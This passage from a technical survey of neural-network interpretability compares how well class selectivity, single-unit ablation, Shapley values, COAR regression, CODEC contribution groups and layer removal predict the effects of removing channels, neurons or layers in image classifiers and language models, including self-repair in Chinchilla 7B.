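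### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Visualizations of image networks often turn up channels that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as beds or dog heads, and it is natural to suppose that the network depends on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

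where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A channel that averages 3 on pictures of ships and 1 on everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1. The index is not a contribution, because it leaves out the weights that connect the channel to later layers. It is also a ratio, so a channel whose activations are all a hundred times smaller gets the same score.

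Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded the change in loss on test images. They compared damage with selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In a small dense network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels again mattered no more than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

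Engineers who prune networks had already found that a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, is a good guide to how much damage removing it does. Selectivity was unrelated to this norm in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

Combining neurons from different layers can hide a relation that holds within each layer. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, while two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers it by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons, higher selectivity is associated with less damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern, known as Simpson's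 paradox, in dense networks. They ranked neurons by a related measure of selectivity and removed increasing numbers of them in that order. Across a whole network the ranking predicted the damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within single layers of ReLU networks, removing selective neurons generally did more harm. The paradox can't be the whole explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, however, since Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately.

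Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because they expected single removals to reveal little. Their networks had many more neurons than the task needed, so other neurons could often compensate for a missing one. Removing a group often reduced performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to become selective. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity while the network learns. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. Timing may matter, though, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity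 is important for learning during the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a channel can matter a lot to one class while barely affecting the average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed this with AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Channel 115 of the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting its weights and bias to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

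Removing one channel can greatly reduce accuracy on a single class while barely changing overall accuracy, because each of the 365 classes has the same number of test images, 200. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

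Zhou and colleagues then correlated four properties of each channel with the damage. In their paper, a negative correlation means that removing a channel with more of the property does more damage, evidently because they enter losses of accuracy as negative numbers. The table restates the results in terms of damage. Class correlation is the correlation between a channel's activation and the predicted probability of a class. Concept alignment is the overlap between where the channel is active and where a labelled object appears.

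| Property of the channel | Damage to overall accuracy as the property rises | Damage to the worst-hit class as the property rises |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | falls | rises strongly |
| Class correlation | falls | rises strongly |
| Concept alignment | falls | rises, less strongly |
| L1 norm of the weights | rises | rises |

The first column agrees with Morcos and colleagues. The second shows that selectivity predicts how badly removing a channel hurts some class, which their measure did not detect. The weight norm predicts both kinds of damage.

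The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will look large partly by chance, since each class has only 200 images. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, which gives an equal number of new directions, each a mixture of channels. They then zeroed one direction at a time and rotated back. The largest drop was generally smaller than when they removed a real channel, so the specialization belongs to the channels and is not an artefact of taking a maximum.

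A channel's class selectivity also helps predict which class is harmed most by removing that channel. A simple classifier using class selectivity, trained on the channels of three copies of the network, identified that class correctly about 38 per cent of the time in two other copies, against 0.3 per cent for a uniform guess among 365 classes.

To study groups, Zhou and colleagues picked a class and removed channels greedily, each time taking the one whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five channels lowered it by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. This shows that small damaging groups exist, but not that any ranking would find them, because they chose the channels by measuring the damage at each step. They do not mention testing the chosen groups on images not used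 in the search, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

How concentrated a class's information is depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, randomly switching off half the fifth layer's channels in each batch. Removing any one of those channels after training did much less damage to the class it affected most, but removing channels in the fourth layer did more.

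### Sharing credit between channels

Single removals miss channels that duplicate each other, as in the network with a capped sum described earlier. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging a component's effect over every combination of the others. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

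$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

Equivalently, one adds the components to an empty network in random order, measures how much performance changes when $i$ is added, and averages this change over all orders.

Suppose the output is $\max(a, b)$, both channels equal 1, and removing a channel sets it to zero. Removing either channel alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Starting with both removed, restoring $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, while restoring it after $b$ adds nothing. The Shapley value of $a$ averages these two contributions, which gives 1/2, and the same is true of $b$. The table compares this case with two others.

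| Output | Cost of removing $a$ | Cost of removing $b$ | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, even though either channel is dispensable in the first row and neither is in the last. The values divide the total fairly, but they can't be used to predict the effect of a particular removal.

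"Fairly" here means meeting four conditions, and Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, reproduce the classic proof that only the Shapley value meets all four. The values must add up to the total, which is the completeness property. A component that always adds the same amount must receive that amount. Relabelling the components must not change their values. If the performance measure is a weighted sum of other measures, each component's value must be the same weighted sum of its values for those measures.

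### Neuron Shapley

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer, too many to compute their Shapley values exactly. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling random orders of the filters. For each order, they started with the intact network and removed filters one by one, fixing each filter's output at its average. They credited each filter with the drop in accuracy its removal caused on a batch of 128 images. Averaging a filter's drops over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

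They reduced computation in two ways. First, they stopped removing filters once accuracy fell below a threshold and credited the remaining filters in that random order with zero, because removing about a tenth of the filters at random already ruins the network. Second, because they only wanted to identify the top 100 filters, they kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and went on sampling only the filters whose interval still contained the 100th-largest estimate. Statisticians call this kind of adaptive sampling a multi-armed bandit method. In a smaller network, SqueezeNet, it used about one-eleventh as many samples as plain sampling and gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

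The Shapley formula gives equal weight to groups of every size, but because this network collapses early, removing a filter has almost no effect unless it is among the first tenth removed. Its Shapley value is therefore roughly a tenth of its average effect in networks that still have at least nine-tenths of their filters.

Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing twenty reduced it to 8 per cent, close to the collapse at thirty filters described earlier, while removing twenty random filters had no effect. Zhou and colleagues measured small overall losses, but they removed one channel at a time in another network, so the results don't contradict each other. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found that single removals do the most damage.

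Ghorbani and Zou ran the method again for single classes, using the share of a class's images that the network recognizes as the performance measure. They left out the fifth of filters that mattered most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing 40 filters severely damaged recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. They compared the ranking with rankings by the size of a filter's weights, by the size of its response and by the damage from removing it alone, and the Shapley ranking was generally the most effective. For carousels they also give figures for conductance:

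| Ranking | Accuracy on carousels, 10 filters removed | Accuracy on carousels, 20 filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20% | 8% |
| Conductance | 64% | 40% |

The test used 25 images per class, so each image counts for 4 points, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. However, the comparison favours the Shapley values, because Ghorbani and Zou computed them with the same performance measure and kind of removal as in the test, while conductance measures changes in a logit relative to a black image. Some of the advantage probably comes from this match and not from averaging over combinations. Shapley values also beat the removal of single filters, which is a fairer comparison because it can use the same measure and replacement value.

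The same filters can rank very differently under another measure. Ghorbani and Zou also scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they help an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the filters' values for ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 filters that helped the attacker most cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. An attacker who knows which filters are gone can still design a new attack. In SqueezeNet, trained to classify faces by gender, some filters had negative values on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent.

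### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Instead of choosing a fair way to share credit, one can look for the scores that best predict what removals do. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given image, they set a random 5 or 10 per cent of the network's components to zero and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They repeat this with many random sets and fit the linear model

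$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the component's score for that image.

The COAR experiments used 50,000 random ablations for the 2,306 filters of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 100,000 for the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the components were 82,944 rows of weight matrices, and the fit used 200,000 ablations.

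Shah and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the margin under new random ablations. For each image, they computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins, and they averaged the results over images. They compared COAR with leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing each component alone, and with a gradient estimate of that effect. They also adapted conductance and internal influence to the task. For the ImageNet networks, they fitted COAR with 5 per cent of components ablated, so the 10 per cent columns test it on larger removals than it was fitted to.

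| Score | ResNet-50, 5% ablated | ResNet-50, 10% ablated | Vision transformer, 5% ablated | Vision transformer, 10% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times parameter | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Conductance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Internal influence | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The scores in the leave-one-out row measure exactly what removing each filter does by itself, but their sum poorly predicts the effect of removing 1,136 filters of ResNet-50 at once. A better approximation of single removals couldn't fix that, because the error comes from interactions between filters. COAR also uses one number per filter, but it measures each filter's effect while many others are missing, which roughly doubles the correlation.

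With a correlation of 0.65, the scores account for only about 42 per cent of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest must come from interactions that a sum of single scores cannot capture, and some from error in estimating 22,720 weights with 100,000 samples. Shah and colleagues describe the decline in correlation on larger ablations as graceful, which fits ResNet-18 better than ResNet-50. In ResNet-18, the correlation fell from about 0.74 to 0.68 as the ablated share rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

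The near-zero results for conductance do not necessarily contradict its correlation of 0.79 in Inception, because the two tests were very different. The earlier test removed single filters from the top of the conductance ranking and measured one logit, while this one removed large random groups of filters and measured a difference between logits.

A COAR score depends on the share of components ablated, as the redundant pair shows. Suppose each channel is missing with probability $p$, independently of the other. The fitted score for $a$ is the average output when $a$ is present minus the average when it is missing. For $\max(a,b)$, the output is always 1 when $a$ is present and averages $1-p$ when $a$ is missing, so the score is $p$. For $\min(a,b)$, the score is $1-p$. At 5 per cent the scores are 0.05 and 0.95, which distinguish a dispensable channel from an indispensable one. Leave-one-out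 corresponds to $p = 0$, with scores of 0 and 1. The Shapley value does not distinguish the two channels, because it is the average score over all $p$ from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 in both cases.

COAR scores can also help choose which group of filters to remove. To make ResNet-50 stop recognizing chain-link fences, Shah and colleagues looked for filters with much higher scores on pictures of fences than on other pictures. Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on that class from 66 to 20 per cent and left overall accuracy unchanged. The same edit lowered accuracy on sketches of fences from 54.9 to 27.5 per cent. As with AlexNet's bed channel, these filters would have seemed unimportant if only overall accuracy had been measured.

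Shah and colleagues caution that zeroing causes unfamiliar activations in later layers, and that COAR's predictions include the network's response to them. They report that the method also works with replacements other than zero, but the effects to predict are different for each replacement.

### Every decomposition implies a way of removing things

Gevaert and Saeys prove that this dependence on the method of removal is unavoidable. They consider a function $f$ of several inputs. The inputs could be the activations of one layer's channels, and $f$ the rest of the network. A removal operator $P_T$ turns $f$ into a function that no longer depends on the inputs in the set $T$, for example by fixing them at zero or averaging over them. Removing nothing must leave $f$ unchanged. An additive decomposition, in their sense, writes $f$ as a sum of terms $g_S$, one for each subset $S$ of the inputs,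 including the empty set. Each $g_S$ depends only on the inputs in $S$.

Given a way of removing inputs, one can build such a decomposition by subtraction. For two channels the terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
g_\emptyset &= P_{ab}f, \\
g_a &= P_b f - P_{ab}f, \\
g_b &= P_a f - P_{ab}f, \\
g_{ab} &= f - P_a f - P_b f + P_{ab}f .
\end{aligned}$$

The term for $a$ is what $a$ adds when $b$ is absent, and the last term is the interaction, which is whatever the single terms leave unexplained. The theorem also states the converse, that every additive decomposition arises in this way from some set of removal operators. The proof starts with any decomposition and defines "removing $T$" as dropping every term whose subset includes a member of $T$. What remains doesn't depend on $T$, and applying the subtraction formula to these operators gives back the original terms.

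For $\max(a,b)$ with both channels at 1, setting removed channels to zero gives $g_\emptyset = 0$, $g_a = g_b = 1$ and $g_{ab} = -1$. If both channels are 1 on every input, replacing removed channels with their averages instead gives $g_\emptyset = 1$ and makes the other terms zero. Both decompositions add up to the output exactly, but they assign different contributions to each channel.

Gevaert and Saeys give a similar example with inputs 0 and 2, where setting removed inputs to zero makes the first input irrelevant. A replacement value of 1 would not change this, although they write that it would. The output is 2 with or without the first input if the second is present, and 1 either way if the second is removed. A replacement value of 3 would make the first input matter, because removing it would then raise the output from 2 to 3.

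So the division of a network's output into contributions depends on how one removes a channel. For a logit that is linear in the channels, fixing removed channels at constant values makes all the interaction terms zero, leaving only the choice of constants. For other outputs, assigning one number to each channel also requires choosing how to divide the interaction terms. Shapley values split each term equally among the channels involved. In the first decomposition of $\max(a,b)$, each channel has its own contribution of 1 and receives half of the interaction term of $-1$, which gives the 1/2 found earlier.

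Some decompositions that the theorem covers are less useful than others. A trivial one puts the whole function into the joint term of all the inputs, which corresponds to the odd rule that removing any input turns the output to zero. Gevaert and Saeys also describe decompositions that introduce unnecessary terms. Suppose $f$ is $x_1$, and a second input $x_2$, which $f$ ignores, always equals $x_1$. If one removes an input by averaging over the values it could take given the others, $x_2$ gets a term of its own, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. That may be useful for finding what information a channel carries, but for finding what the network uses, $x_2$ should have a contribution of zero.

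Gevaert and Saeys prove that each function has a unique smallest collection of interactions that any decomposition must include. Every decomposition of $\max(a,b)$, for example, needs a joint term for $a$ and $b$. The two channels therefore interact regardless of how one removes them, although the size of the interaction depends on the removal method.

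## Channel contributions in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Shapley values and COAR both account for how filters act together, but they require running the network thousands of times with different sets of filters missing. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead computed each channel's contribution on 50,000 images and searched for channels that tend to contribute together. Their method, CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), grew out of retinal research, which distinguishes what a cell responds to from its effect on the cells it feeds. An activation reflects only the response, while a contribution combines the response with the effect.

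### One number per channel

CODEC needs a single output to explain. Contributions to all 1,000 ImageNet logits would fill a large three-dimensional array for every layer, so Melander and colleagues used only the network's highest logit for each image. They also tried the difference between the top two logits, which doesn't change when both rise equally, and found similar sparsity. Their removal tests on the image classifier ResNet-50 used only the top logit.

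Melander and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to the hidden units, in ten steps from the baseline to the full image. This calculation is the same as the fast formula for conductance. For a convolutional layer, it gives a signed value at every position of every channel, and summing these values over positions gives one number per channel. They did this for the whole ImageNet validation set at 16 layers of ResNet-50, which took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor. A version that computes one gradient per image, at the actual input, took 1.3 hours.

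### Sparsity across depth

To measure how unevenly a layer's contributions are spread over its $d$ channels, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index,

$$H(c) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert c\rVert_1 / \lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute contributions and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all contributions have the same size and 1 when only one channel contributes. Four channels that contribute 3, −1, 0 and 0 score 0.74.

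Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and became sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of channels is functionally relevant to each decision. The index can't establish this, because it describes only the scores and doesn't involve removing channels. Multiplication also accounts for some of the gap between contributions and activations. A contribution is roughly an activation times a gradient, and multiplying two uneven lists tends to give a more uneven one. For example, if four channels have activations of 1, 1, 3 and 3 and gradients of 1, 3, 1 and 3, the two lists are unrelated and each scores 0.21, but their products are 1, 3, 3 and 9, which score 0.40.

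Melander and colleagues also averaged the contributions over each class and counted the principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The number rose with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. So although fewer channels dominate on any one image in later layers, which ones dominate seems to vary more from class to class.

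### Channels that help in one place and hurt in another

An activation after a ReLU is never negative, but it can make a negative contribution. Suppose a channel that responds to fur raises the "panda" logit by a total of 6 at positions on the animal and lowers it by a total of 5 at positions in the background. Summed over all positions, its contribution is +1, the same as that of a channel that adds 1 at only one position.

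If the later layers are linear, the sum of +1 correctly predicts the effect of removing the whole channel, because removal deletes both the 6 and the −5. But the sum does not show that zeroing only the background half of the map would raise the logit by 5. The estimate can also easily be wrong when the later layers are not linear, since a modest error in either large term can exceed their small sum.

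To find out how common such channels are, Melander and colleagues separated positive from negative values before summing over positions. In early layers the two totals were highly correlated, so channels with large positive totals usually had large negative ones too. The correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that these channels add and subtract to cancel the repetition, as some cells in the retina do.

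Part of the trend probably follows from the architecture. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so every position in a channel of the last convolutional map has the same weight in a given logit. If one measures contributions from zero, a channel cannot raise the logit at one position and lower it at another on the same image.

### Finding groups of channels

The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active parts. Its input is the list of channel contributions for one image, with negative values set to zero. For ResNet-50, the paper's formula sums each channel's contributions across spatial positions before setting negative values to zero, so the fur channel enters as 1, and a channel with +5 at one position and −6 at another enters as 0.

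The autoencoder computes a set of loadings $z_i$, three times as many as there are channels, and sets every loading below a threshold of 0.9 to zero. It then rebuilds the contributions as

$$\hat c = \sum_i z_i\, m_i ,$$

where each $m_i$ is a fixed list of non-negative channel weights. Melander and colleagues call $m_i$ a mode, and "group" here means the same thing. A group's loading measures how strongly it is present in an image, and its weights show which channels belong to it and how much. On average, the groups accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in contributions. Autoencoders trained on activations did almost equally well, with 84 per cent, so poorer reconstruction is unlikely to explain why activation groups did worse in the removal tests.

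To link groups to classes, Melander and colleagues correlated each group's loading over the 50,000 images with a list of ones and zeros marking which images belong to a class. In ResNet-50, contribution groups correlated with classes more strongly than activation groups did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never received class labels, but the contributions already contain a good deal of class information because the gradient starts from the logit of the class that the network chose. Unlike activations, contributions in a middle layer therefore depend on what all the later layers compute. The network usually chooses the right class; the ResNet-50 that Shah and colleagues used had an accuracy of 75.4 per cent.

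### Removing and keeping channels in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues ran the removal test on all 1,000 classes. For each target class, they took the group that correlated with it most and sorted the channels by their weight in that group. They then removed either the top channels or all the others from the layer. They measured accuracy on the target class and on a randomly chosen off-target class, each as a fraction of the intact network's accuracy. Repeating this for different percentages of channels gives one curve for the target class and one for the off-target class, and the area between them measures how selective the damage is. They ran the same test with groups built from activations.

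Removing 2 per cent of the channels (about 20 in a layer with 1,024), chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Across all classes, removing contribution groups targeted a class more reliably than removing activation groups, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the class altogether. For the broader category of dogs, Melander and colleagues combined all the groups with a correlation above 0.2 and removed their channels from late layers. The network could then no longer classify dogs but still recognized most other things.

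The damage was mainly to the intended class rather than to the off-target class used as a control. This is good evidence that the chosen channels matter more to the intended class than to others.

The results for keeping channels are harder to interpret. Melander and colleagues report that the reduced networks classified only the target class accurately. But a network that labeled every picture "black widow" would also be right on all black widows and wrong on everything else. This is a real possibility, because the kept channels are the ones that raise that class's logit. To rule it out, we would need to know how often the reduced network labels other things as black widows. Lundstrom and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an early convolutional layer of ResNet-152. When they removed channels in order of their conductance for lemons, lowest first, the network soon became very accurate on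 lemons, while accuracy on the median class fell below what it was when channels were removed at random.

Removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues tentatively attribute to a change in how the network represents meaning. The cause may be simpler, because channels on the two sides of this boundary are not equivalent units. Block 7, counting from zero, doubles the number of channels in ResNet-50's block outputs from 512 to 1,024 and halves the width of its feature maps.

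Activation groups are also a weak baseline, since Dhamdhere and colleagues found that activation hardly predicted the effect of removing a filter in Inception. A harder test would compare the contribution groups with gradient times activation, or with a plain ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class. For pandas, the best group's weights correlated at 0.6 with the average contributions on panda images, so the two rankings would overlap but differ. Lundstrom and colleagues had damaged recognition of lemons using class averages alone, and it is unclear how much the autoencoder adds.

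The experiment also does not compare each channel's contribution with the effect of removing that channel. Melander and colleagues say that removing a positive contribution should lower the target, but they measured accuracy after removing sets of channels, ordered by group weight. Groups could target a class well even if many individual contributions were poor estimates of the effect of removal.

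Shah and colleagues found near-zero correlations for conductance in the same two architectures, but these results do not settle how well contributions rank channels within one layer, because the random sets included components from every layer. They predicted the output by adding up the scores of all the components left intact. Conductance divides up the output again in each layer, so scores from different layers overlap, and there is little reason to expect their sum to predict the output.

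### What positive contributions leave out

CODEC's groups contain only channels that raise the top logit, but channels that lower a logit can also decide a prediction. Shah and colleagues showed this by using COAR scores to correct a ResNet-50's mistakes. The network had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard". They looked for filters whose scores for the correct answer were much lower on this picture than on others, then zeroed three of them, which changed the prediction to "ballpoint pen". With a separate edit for each image, they could correct every mistake on the validation set, and the median edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

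They obtained a larger effect in CLIP, a model that labels pictures by matching them to text and can be fooled by words written on an object. Removing 300 components raised its accuracy on new pictures containing such words from 51 to 89 per cent, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures. A list of positive contributions to the correct answer would have omitted these components.

Negative contributions may also help a network separate an object from its background. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, turned the channels of a network's last stage into pictures by passing their activations backwards through the network, then combined the pictures using the classifier's weights for the predicted class. In photographs of birds and pets, the positively and negatively weighted halves of this combination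 both showed the whole scene, with similar shares of their energy on the animal. Their sum was much more concentrated on the animal in all four networks tested.

For example, suppose the positive half has a strength of 5 on the animal and 4 on the background, and the negative half has −4 on both. The sum is then 1 on the animal and 0 on the background. Shu's result suggests that the positive half alone gives a misleading idea of which part of the image the class score depends on. The result concerns reconstructed pictures, so it doesn't measure how much a prediction would change without the negative channels.

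Some suppression doesn't appear in positive or negative contributions. *What is Missing?* (2026) looks at channels that respond to the absence of something. It compared images containing the patches that activate a channel least with images containing random patches, and found a significant difference for most final-layer channels in the classifiers it examined. When the suppressing feature is absent, the channel that detects it has an activation near zero, so it contributes almost nothing and setting it to zero has almost no effect. The prediction might still change if the feature appeared.

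### Weaker effects in a vision transformer

A vision transformer keeps a residual stream for each patch of the image, as a language model does for each token. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC at three places in each of ViT-B's 12 blocks: the 768 coordinates of the residual stream after the block, which they call token features, the 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and the 768 attention outputs before the layer mixes its heads. They summed over patches instead of positions and used the probability of the top class as the target.

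In the vision transformer, contributions were again sparser than activations, but their sparsity fell in the early blocks before rising in later ones. In the feed-forward layers, it dropped again at the end. For this model, Melander and colleagues separated positive and negative contributions before summing over patches. A channel that adds 5 on some patches and subtracts 6 on others is therefore counted as 5, even though it lowers the target overall.

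The removal test was smaller than the one on ResNet-50, with six trials per layer. Each trial used ten random target classes and ten images per class, and removed between 1 and 99 per cent of the channels in order of group weight.

Contribution groups worked best on token features. Removing them hurt the target class more than off-target classes, and this selectivity mostly increased with depth. Removing activation groups had little selective effect, and in the deeper half of the network it hurt off-target classes more than the target. Yet for token features and attention, activation groups correlated with classes more strongly than contribution groups did, so a group's correlation with a class is a poor guide to whether the network needs that group to recognize the class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of the most active late channels carry information about a class while suppressing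 that class.

The effects were weaker in the feed-forward layers. Contribution groups were more selective than activation groups in the later layers before layer 10, and about equally selective at layer 10. Both lost their effect in the last layers, although their correlation with classes stayed high. Attention gave the weakest results. Contribution groups showed some selectivity in the deepest layers, and activation groups showed almost none.

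Melander and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to the residual stream, which carries information around these layers. Removing an entire feed-forward or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent, and they treat this as the most that removing a group could achieve. But removing a whole layer also removes the channels that lower the target, so this is not a strict limit. If three neurons add +5, −4 and +1 to a logit, removing all three lowers it by 2, but removing only the +5 lowers it by 5. Removing only positive contributors could in principle lower performance more than removing the whole layer, so the layer's small total effect does not fully explain why removing these groups did so little.

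## Chinchilla 7B: what a layer writes to the output against what its removal costs

Removing an entire layer of the vision transformer did little damage. Removing a layer from a language model also tends to do less damage than one would expect, partly because later layers compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues showed this in 2023, in the first large comparison of direct contributions with ablation in a language model. They used Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer.

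### Two measurements of every layer

The prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact collection with the last part left for the model to fill in, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each of 1,209 prompts, McGrath and colleagues took the token the model ranked first and measured every layer in two ways at the last position of the prompt.

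The first measurement was the layer's direct contribution to that token's logit, with the normalization scale held at its value in the intact run. The second was the fall in the logit under resample ablation, in which the layer's output was replaced with outputs from 15 other prompts. Both measurements used centred logits, which are logits minus their average over the whole vocabulary. The 64 layers and 1,209 prompts gave about 77,000 pairs of measurements.

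One would expect removing a layer to lower a logit by at least as much as the layer directly adds to it. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball" and later layers also use its output. Removing the layer takes away the 2 and also deprives the later layers of an input they normally have, which should make them work worse if it changes them at all. The logit should then fall by 2 or more.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer from Chinchilla 7B lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. The two measurements were poorly correlated everywhere except in the late layers, where few layers remain that could respond to a removal. Early layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect on the answer, but removing them did a lot of damage. Ranking layers by direct contribution would therefore put the early layers too low and many of the middle ones too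 high.

### What the later layers did

To find out why removing a layer did less damage than its contribution suggested, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and remeasured the direct contribution of every later layer. If $d$ is the removed layer's contribution and $c$ is the total change in the later layers' contributions, the logit changes by $-d + c$, ignoring normalization. In the middle of the network, $c$ made up for about 70 per cent of $d$, so removing a layer that contributed 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

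The compensation was quite regular there. When they removed attention layer 23, differences in its direct contribution across prompts accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in $c$. For every attention layer past the 13th, $c$ rose by less than 1 for each unit of $d$, so the later layers did not fully restore the answer.

Even when later layers make up for a fairly steady share of a removed layer's contribution, a larger contribution can go with a smaller loss. Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 to the logit on one prompt and 2.5 on another, and after its removal the later layers restore 1.3 and 1.9, both fairly close to 70 per cent. The logit then falls by 0.7 on the first prompt and by 0.6 on the second. Because the loss is a small difference between two larger numbers, modest variation in either of them can change the order.

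McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of change behind the compensation. When they removed attention layer 18 in their main example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The second change was in the late feed-forward layers, many of which lower the logit of the top token in the intact model. They lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and a later feed-forward layer subtracts 1 in response. Without the attention layer, the feed-forward layer subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. Which change mattered more depended on the depth of the removed layer. Later attention layers contributed considerably more to the response when the removed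 layer was early. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers.

One earlier explanation for such behaviour was dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing parts, but Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues found the result puzzling because protecting against damage that never happens in normal use seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would make some redundancy useful.

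### Normalization and individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made a similar comparison with smaller components and ordinary text. They replaced single attention heads in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with the heads' outputs on unrelated text, and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

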